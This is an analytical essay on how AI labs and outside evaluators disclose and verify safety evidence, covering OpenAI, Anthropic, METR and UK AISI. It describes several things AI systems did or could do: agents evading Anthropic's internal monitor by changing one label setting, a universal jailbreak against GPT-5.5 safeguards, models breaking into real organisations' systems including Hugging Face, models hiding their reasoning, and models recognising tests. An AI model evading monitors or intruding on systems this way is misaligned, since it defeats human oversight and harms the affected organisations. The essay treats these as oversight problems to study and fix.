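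OpenAI wrote that its models were close to the "High" threshold in its safety framework but had not reached it. A model crosses that threshold when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI gave results for o3 on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI considered the test nearly too easy to be useful. On the others, OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts. If anything, these scores suggest that o3 was dangerous. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think that a model can beat experts on written questions and still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work, but it did not give them or say what score would have led it to conclude that o3 had crossed the threshold.

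Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help people consistently or completely through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It shared figures only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert or thought it was safe even if stronger.

The hacking results had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models could not do well enough to be dangerous on professional-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without using the internet, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been dangerous. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better on three simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already beaten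 two of them. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to make its conclusion believable, but it too published no threshold.

Outsiders found elicitation even harder to judge, and where they could see it, it was sometimes poor. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous at hacking turned out to be right, but its tests had not shown this.

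The number of attempts affects scores in safety reports as it does in launch posts, but the incentive is reversed. A lab wants a high score when it advertises a model and a low one when it tests for dangerous abilities. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic allowed a single attempt at tasks that measured whether models could do AI research. Google DeepMind did the same at first and reported a score of about 0.15, which rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. A single attempt is also the cheapest and simplest way to run a test, so the choice does not prove that a lab wanted a low score.

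### One lab's biology argument, a year later

Anthropic's argument about biological weapons improved at one step and failed at another. In 2025 the company said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was below the "thresholds of concern" and did not need the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic published most of the steps in its safety argument for Sonnet 4. Its safety framework described the threat and the level of ability that would require more protection. It also published results from its tests, which included an experiment on how much the model helped people and a set of questions about biological weapons. But it mostly did not explain what its thresholds for the individual tests meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. It pointed out several times that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This did not show that Sonnet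 4 was below the level requiring more protection, since Opus 4 could have been far enough above it that a weaker model was above it too.

By October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was no longer suggesting that the company's models lacked such abilities. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the models had very strong biological safeguards because trials of how much the models helped people had given "concerning results". He added that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons. An argument from safeguards avoids the difficulty of proving that a model cannot do something, but it holds only if the safeguards work.

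In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It then retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Fuller reasoning in the earlier documents would not have helped readers, because Anthropic itself believed the protection was in place, and somebody had to test whether it was working.

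Anthropic improved the form of its argument more clearly on misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight numbered claims, so a reader who disagrees can say exactly where. One claim is that the models probably do not have strong hidden abilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that Anthropic does not know about. Others concern misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and the chance that monitoring and other controls would prevent a catastrophe. The report also explicitly claims that Anthropic considered the right threats, which most arguments leave unstated.

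Anthropic judged unknown, severe misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers had deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It described each line, taken alone, as showing at most that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from the combination is reasonable if the four would fail for different reasons, but much less so if one fault could undermine several at once. Anthropic listed one such fault as a limitation. Models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could distort both the direct tests and what Anthropic learned from earlier models.

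### Surveys of disclosure

Few other companies publish anything as detailed as Anthropic does. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The indicators, each with an example of a satisfactory disclosure, range from a model's training data and computing power to its effects on society. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, had to research six themselves using public information, and let companies respond.

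The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36. Part of the fall may come from changes in method, because the team rewrote many indicators and added companies. But the team also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

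Companies tended to publish evaluations of both capabilities and risks, and they ran a wide range of tests on their main models, so testing was not their weakest area. But outsiders could do little to check the results. Companies often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

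A second survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), ranks companies differently. It used AI models to search for public documentation on 50 models and mark each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. xAI, which came joint last in the transparency index, was among the companies that scored about 80%. Safety information had the largest gaps. Across the 50 models, documentation of deceptive behaviour lost 148 of a possible 200 points, and documentation of child safety tests lost 116.

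The two surveys measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety tests, but their system checked whether a topic appeared in detail, not whether the detail justified a conclusion, so OpenAI's biology results for o3 could earn full marks. The transparency index gives much more weight to training data and computing power, which matter a great deal to the public but reveal little about whether a model is safe to release. Neither survey can replace reading the argument and judging whether it works.

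### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR has done this several times for Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one from METR (2025), which agreed that the risk was low. METR's main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which the tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

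The next case shows how the truth of a claim differs from the support for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

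METR found a gap at the threat step too. Anthropic had considered AI taking over research completely, but AI that greatly sped up AI research without taking it over could also be dangerous. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

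The conclusion Anthropic published was therefore probably true at the time, but Anthropic had not given readers enough reason to believe it. This matters more for the next model than for this one, because a lab that reaches the right answer by a weak method will use that method again.

METR reached a similar verdict on misalignment in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would have stopped them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also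 thought its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a longer investigation might have found better or worse evidence. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This objection is serious because two reports could be identical in length, tone and conclusion but differ in how much they should reassure a reader. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods produce a "low" rating in 90% of cases where the risk is low. If they also produce a "low" rating in 60% of cases where the risk is high, a reassuring report lowers the reader's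 estimate only to 14%. If they do so in just 10% of those cases, the estimate drops below 3%.

Labs that argue a model is safe because its abilities are limited also have to make that argument again for every stronger model, and the evidence for it is getting weaker. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model fitted the existing trend. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities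 were becoming harder to measure.

Thresholds can also fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because models are supposed to cross an early-warning threshold before they become dangerous. But the threshold is of little use if the lab cannot tell whether its models have crossed it.

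### Why labs publish less than they know

Labs have some good reasons for leaving details out of safety reports. A full account of a biology test could show an attacker which stages of making a weapon are hardest and what the right answers are. Describing exactly how a monitoring system works could help people or a misaligned model evade it.

Competition is another reason for withholding evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, based on extensive access to private information. The report explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Preventing that serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but it also serves safety if faster progress is dangerous,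 and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

None of this explains the most common gap in 2025 safety reports, which was not saying what result would have worried the lab. OpenAI could have said what would count as a worrying score on a troubleshooting test without revealing any of the questions.

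Labs can also fairly say that nobody yet knows how to prove what critics want them to prove. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who accepts much of this, called the science of whether people could lose control of AI "nascent" and said it has no settled methods (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Labs report scores on alignment tests, for instance, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic has run into the same limits. Its best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy by August 2026, and the blogger who read all 186 pages thought the company kept its "low" rating with noticeably less conviction.

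Cotra concluded that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to cleanly verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An outside check of such claims would therefore achieve little. Cotra wanted labs and evaluators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists could form their own views and competitors could copy safety methods that work. Publishing it would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, who could otherwise give a friendly verdict without showing how they reached it.

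Labs also publish things that embarrass them. The August report has sections on several of Anthropic's mistakes, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had let its grading system see much of its models' written reasoning during training, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and had once let unrestricted agents work with sensitive resources without monitoring. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". These admissions are strong evidence that Anthropic does not publish only what flatters it, but weaker evidence that its overall conclusion is right, because some of the mistakes make the models' good behaviour harder to interpret.

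### Whether more time would close the gaps

Haste does explain some errors. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, partly so that it could disclose its findings quickly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that when Anthropic staff found them in August, they discovered a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The quick search had undercounted the incidents, which favoured the company, and a slower search corrected the error.

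The missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" looks like the same kind of slip. A larger survey would also have taken longer. But Anthropic's risk reports are less exposed to competitive pressure than its system cards, because the company publishes them on their own schedule rather than with each new model. METR found large gaps in both the February and August 2026 reports. If launch pressure were the main cause of such gaps, these reports should have been much better.

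After METR criticized the February report, Anthropic prepared changes, and METR reviewed the expected new version. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The extra writing time did not supply the missing evidence, though more time for research might have. Anthropic had also revised its report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 within three weeks of the version that METR (2026) first reviewed, so the company does respond to criticism.

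The differences between companies also suggest that haste is not the full explanation. Wan and colleagues think these differences mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for such information before they buy. Mamirov and colleagues suggest several causes: documentation is expensive, details can help competitors, the people who know the answers work in different teams, and nobody has agreed on what a report should contain. They did not test these explanations, only the first of which has much to do with time.

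An agreed format would deal with the last of them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each test result, covering what the test measures, how the tester ran it and who reported it. Earlier proposals, such as STREAM and Audit Cards, covered parts of this, but most such formats remained proposals. Reuel and colleagues built software that fills in the record from existing sources, and applied it to more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models.

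At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. These figures may overstate the gaps in labs' own safety documents, because most of the results are ordinary benchmark scores and the software can only find details published in a form it can read.

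A completed card would show whether two biology scores are comparable. The lab would still have to explain why the score is low enough, which OpenAI did not do for o3. When Reuel and colleagues compared results reported by both a developer and an outsider, they found that the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic details and the developers none. A developer has to choose those settings before running the test, so writing them down would take very little time.

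## Who checks the labs, and on what terms

In Kovach and Rosenstiel's terms, a lab describing its own model is a source. It has the information and a stake in how the story is reported. The reporter's job of checking falls to external evaluators, government institutes and journalists. Kovach and Rosenstiel never assigned these roles, but their complaint that sources were gaining power over reporters may fit AI better than their complaint about speed.

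Kovach and Rosenstiel blamed sources' growing skill at manipulating the press as well as competition among outlets. Poynter (2019) said this competition created "a sellers' market" for information. When well-connected reporters broke stories, their rivals complained to officials about uneven access. Press officers then found it easier to give everyone the same information and forbid officials to talk even to reporters they trusted.

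A lab is in a stronger position than those officials were. A reporter turned away by one official can try another, but an evaluator can get an unreleased model only from the company that made it. A leaker also needs the press to reach the public, while a lab can publish its own test results. If a lab and an evaluator fail to agree, the evaluator has nothing to test and the lab can still launch. That is why Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on labs' "good side".

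Speed and source power are hard to separate during a launch, because a lab in a hurry and a lab with the upper hand might both give an evaluator only a week. Work with no release date offers a clearer test. If haste is the main problem, evaluators should get much better terms for that work.

### What an evaluator has to agree to

A lab first decides whether to let outsiders evaluate its models. METR lists 15 evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and twelve were partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. Anyone can download the weights of these models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so METR didn't need permission to test them. METR also occasionally tests other models independently after their public release.

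The lab also chooses which version the evaluator sees. In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for hacking, and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI was unable to run proper tests of the final version. OpenAI said its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of the safeguards it launched, because UK AISI's finding was about an earlier version.

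Evaluators also need information they cannot get from the model alone, such as how a lab monitors it, and they agree to keep secrets in exchange. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which company they are working with, and they use codenames. Reporters also protect sources, often because the source has less power than the person the story is about, but in these evaluations the lab is both the source and the subject.

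METR has kept more distance from the labs on money than on the other terms of their arrangement. It takes no compensation for evaluations, and it says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Its funding comes mainly from other donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. But it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations and other research. Without them, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

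Some tests are expensive even when the model is free. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

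Evaluators that refuse the labs' money can still face doubts about their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that has published conditions for evaluators working inside labs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that many of its members share people and funders. For example, Page Hedley, who runs one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and the head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters.

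Bak-Coleman traces much of the money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for the same ties. Former lab staff may go easy on old colleagues, while donors who fear catastrophe may prefer alarming results. Neither possibility shows that a particular finding is wrong, but a reader who cannot see the evidence has to consider both.

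### Who may edit the report

In 2023 METR needed the labs' agreement to publish anything about its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements, that it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

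Terms have improved since then. OpenAI now includes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and supports assessors in publishing more detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Sato, of METR, listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of the checklist it had put to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim findings it had sent the company. Sato says the removals did not affect the conclusions. Readers can at least weigh that claim, because they know what kind of material is missing.

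The best test of source power is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

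The four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without any public notice.

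The right to leave silently could distort what readers learn. Suppose ten labs join a similar project, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave after seeing their private results. Readers would then find serious problems at one lab in eight, when the true figure was three in ten.

METR openly described how much its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the work. For that reason, it offered companies the option to withdraw silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting removals. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful newspaper editor might also have cut those claims, but would be less likely to let the subject of a story withdraw from it without telling readers.

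METR did not tie this project to any product launch, so a race to release a model cannot explain the terms. The project is therefore better evidence for source power than the short testing windows are. But it is only one project, and METR was trying to persuade four companies to accept something new. The comparison with 2023 also shows the evaluator gaining power, whereas Kovach and Rosenstiel thought reporters were losing it.

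### A promise missing from the safety frameworks

A lab could give up some of this power in advance by promising to let outsiders report what they find. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored 0% on the commitment to let external evaluators report without interference.

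A score of zero means that a company made no such promise in its framework, not that it interfered with a report. Stelling and colleagues also warn that written commitments may not reflect practice. But without a standing promise, an evaluator has to ask for editorial freedom while also asking for access, when it is least able to insist.

The frameworks offered little internal checking to make up for this. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and more than half scored zero on having a senior executive dedicated to risk. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 54% overall, three times the median, by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion. That would not help with non-interference, which no company had promised.

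Anthropic has since come closest to making one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei committed the company to hosting an outside team with continuing access to its systems. Under the terms he proposed, Anthropic could remove material that was legally privileged, confidential to a third party, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

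The exception for commercial sensitivity could cover a lot, since almost any detail of how a lab trains its models might help a competitor. Amodei's promise also covers only one kind of evaluation, and it is a chief executive's statement of intent. Altman later committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, but that commitment doesn't cover what they can publish. The wording Charnock and colleagues quote from the companies' frameworks is weaker still. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

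### What journalists can check

Once a model is on sale, journalists can test it without negotiating such contracts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it emphasised the model's improved visual reasoning. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes two tests of that claim. The magazine's researchers asked the model where, when and by whom photographs had been taken, and found a slight improvement. The investigative group Bellingcat tested how well it could work out where a picture was taken, and found it significantly worse than an older OpenAI model.

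Both tasks depend on visual reasoning, so a reporter who ran only one could have confirmed or rejected OpenAI's claim with equal confidence, depending on which. Newsrooms should therefore test the tasks they care about, as the BBC did in 2025, when it found that AI tools often distorted its articles.

Independent tests also matter because a published score may be the best of many. The magazine cites a study which found that OpenAI, Meta, Google and other large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular site for ranking models, and released only the best results. A reporter who copied the ranking accurately would still have repeated results the companies had selected.

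Thorough testing is expensive for a newsroom, and sharing the work is difficult. At a workshop run by Northwestern University researchers, 23 journalists identified six uses of AI that a common news benchmark could cover, including summarising and fact-checking. But newsrooms do these tasks so differently that one set of questions would suit few of them, and many could not share confidential material for others to test on.

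Before a launch, journalists depend on the lab as much as evaluators do. A company can brief several reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, or offer one outlet an exclusive. An embargo removes the race to publish first that worried Kovach and Rosenstiel, and a reporter could use the extra days to consult independent experts. But the extra time achieves little if the terms forbid showing the material to anyone else, or if nobody outside the lab can use the model. A reporter who wants the next briefing also has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

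Leaks can reveal what evaluators under contract to a lab would not report. The *Financial Times* learned about OpenAI's shortened safety tests from eight people. Its readers had to trust anonymous sources, but OpenAI had not chosen what they could learn.

Some coverage of AI claims has been sceptical. Fortune reported Bloom's rebuttal of the Erdős claim, and Scientific American reported that mathematicians were unimpressed by the Olympiad results. In both cases, people outside the labs knew enough to dispute the claim and were willing to do so publicly. A reporter covering a lab's private test for biological weapons may find nobody who is both informed and free to talk. A few good articles also cannot show how often other outlets repeat a lab's launch post without checking it. Measuring that would require counting where each statement came from, as researchers did for the Lewinsky coverage.

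### Audits that state how much the auditor checked

One proposal would make the terms of access visible to readers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use private information to verify labs' safety and security claims, and that they judge each company's practices against its own policies and other standards. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves.

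At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly vouch only for a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors need more private information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the whole organisation. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out that the company was deceiving it about something important.

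These labels would provide the kind of disclosure that encourages checking in Pant and Trombetta's model of competing newsrooms. An outside group named in a system card may have done a month of intensive work or spent a few days with an unfinished model. A stated level would let readers tell the difference, and a lab would get more credit for allowing a thorough audit.

An auditor must be free of the lab's influence, which is difficult if the lab pays the auditor and could look for a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to discipline bad auditors. All this would take time to build, and changes to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

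The proposal has its own conflict of interest, because its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, organisations that might carry out such audits. These staff also know better than most people what labs withhold, so the conflict is a reason to examine the proposal closely but not to dismiss it.

A level of assurance would measure how deeply an auditor had looked, not how good the available tests are. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not get a reliable measurement, and an auditor with full access to a lab could have the same problem.

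### Evaluators inside the lab

Some risks come from how a lab uses AI internally, and an evaluator who only queries a model over the internet will miss them. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, which labs have tried twice. In these assessments, outsiders usually work in the lab's offices with access similar to that of its safety staff.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could change the label and escape monitoring by changing a single setting. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day. More time with the finished model would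 not have exposed either fault.

The other trial followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, went to OpenAI to investigate what its models had done. OpenAI first planned two days of visits and later agreed to more, for a total of six. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any private information from the published report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

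Charnock and colleagues would replace such short visits with a permanent presence. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, keep editorial control, and tell readers whether removing any material affected the conclusions. The lab would have to publish which recommendations it accepted and explain why it rejected any important ones.

Labs would take on risks by hosting evaluators. The evaluators may overhear trade secrets, and a court may demand their notes. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. As long as embedding is voluntary, a lab that invites scrutiny exposes itself to bad publicity and lawsuits that a more secretive competitor avoids. Few people are qualified for the work, so each evaluator placed in a lab may also leave one fewer person to test new models.

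Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also become reluctant to criticise them, as reporters can when they cover one institution for years. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at a lab, like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. Each safeguard has a drawback. Rotation, for instance, removes evaluators just as they have gained the knowledge of the lab's systems that made the Anthropic trial useful.

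### Governments and the power to refuse

Government institutes do not need a lab's business, and they may have expertise that few private groups can match. But UK AISI and US CAISI have also relied on labs to let them test models before release. Transformer praised OpenAI for allowing the tests of GPT-5.5 but objected that such tests achieve little if testers cannot verify the final safeguards and "a company has no obligation to listen to them". On this view, evaluators are not gatekeepers, because they cannot block a release.

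The objection is correct about formal power. Charnock and colleagues describe a real gatekeeper in the American meat industry, where no plant may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. An AI launch can go ahead without an evaluator. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but this doesn't give the auditor a veto over each model.

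Evaluators can still change what a lab does. UK AISI's jailbreak led OpenAI to revise its safeguards, and METR's findings led Anthropic to repair its monitoring. Kovach and Rosenstiel, who did not ask for the old gatekeepers back, thought the outlets that did best were those that did their own research, because such outlets took full responsibility for accuracy and were less likely to repeat other people's mistakes. An evaluator that runs its own tests and publishes the results fits that description even if it cannot block a launch. But it needs the freedom to publish, which is why a lab's right to edit or withdraw matters so much.

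Giving governments a veto would stop labs from ignoring bad results, but mistakes in testing would do more harm. An official with weak tests could hold back a safe model for months, or approve a dangerous one that customers would then trust. Government testers also answer to politicians. In April 2026, Transformer relayed a report that the US Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run US CAISI and reversed its decision while he was joining. A veto would make such appointments matter far more to the companies whose models the institute tests.

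## Standards set in advance and corrections made afterwards

Outsiders can rarely stop a lab from releasing a model, so much depends on the lab's own restraint. Kovach and Rosenstiel also put their hopes in self-restraint, with each news organisation keeping to standards it had announced in advance. A lab's safety framework is such a standard, but it covers more than an editor's rules do because it can forbid the lab to sell a model or even to finish building it.

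### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

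In hacking, a model reaches High if it removes the existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

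OpenAI starts with automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. The group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

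The thresholds are descriptions, so staff must later judge whether a set of scores fits one. Relying on judgment is sensible because a single score can mislead, but it also lets people under pressure reach a convenient answer. As a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had also not worked out in 2025 how it would respond to a model that reached the Critical threshold.

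In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical in hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI gave details on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). After its models broke into Hugging Face, it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Astra went on sale on 3 September.

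The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, though less than a reader of the 2025 text might have expected. Rather than "halt further development," OpenAI paused parts of the work for two weeks, and it attributed the pause to the break-in, not to a test score. It declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so there was no public period when the model was officially over the threshold but not yet safe enough.

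OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The definition of the threshold that OpenAI applied in September was almost word for word the one from 2025. But OpenAI worked out which safeguards were sufficient when it already had a valuable model waiting for release, and standards are set in advance to avoid making such decisions at that point.

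The framework requires staff to set a pass mark for each safeguard. In its September post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison shows that the safeguards improved, but the post did not give the pass mark they had to meet.

### If a rival is less careful

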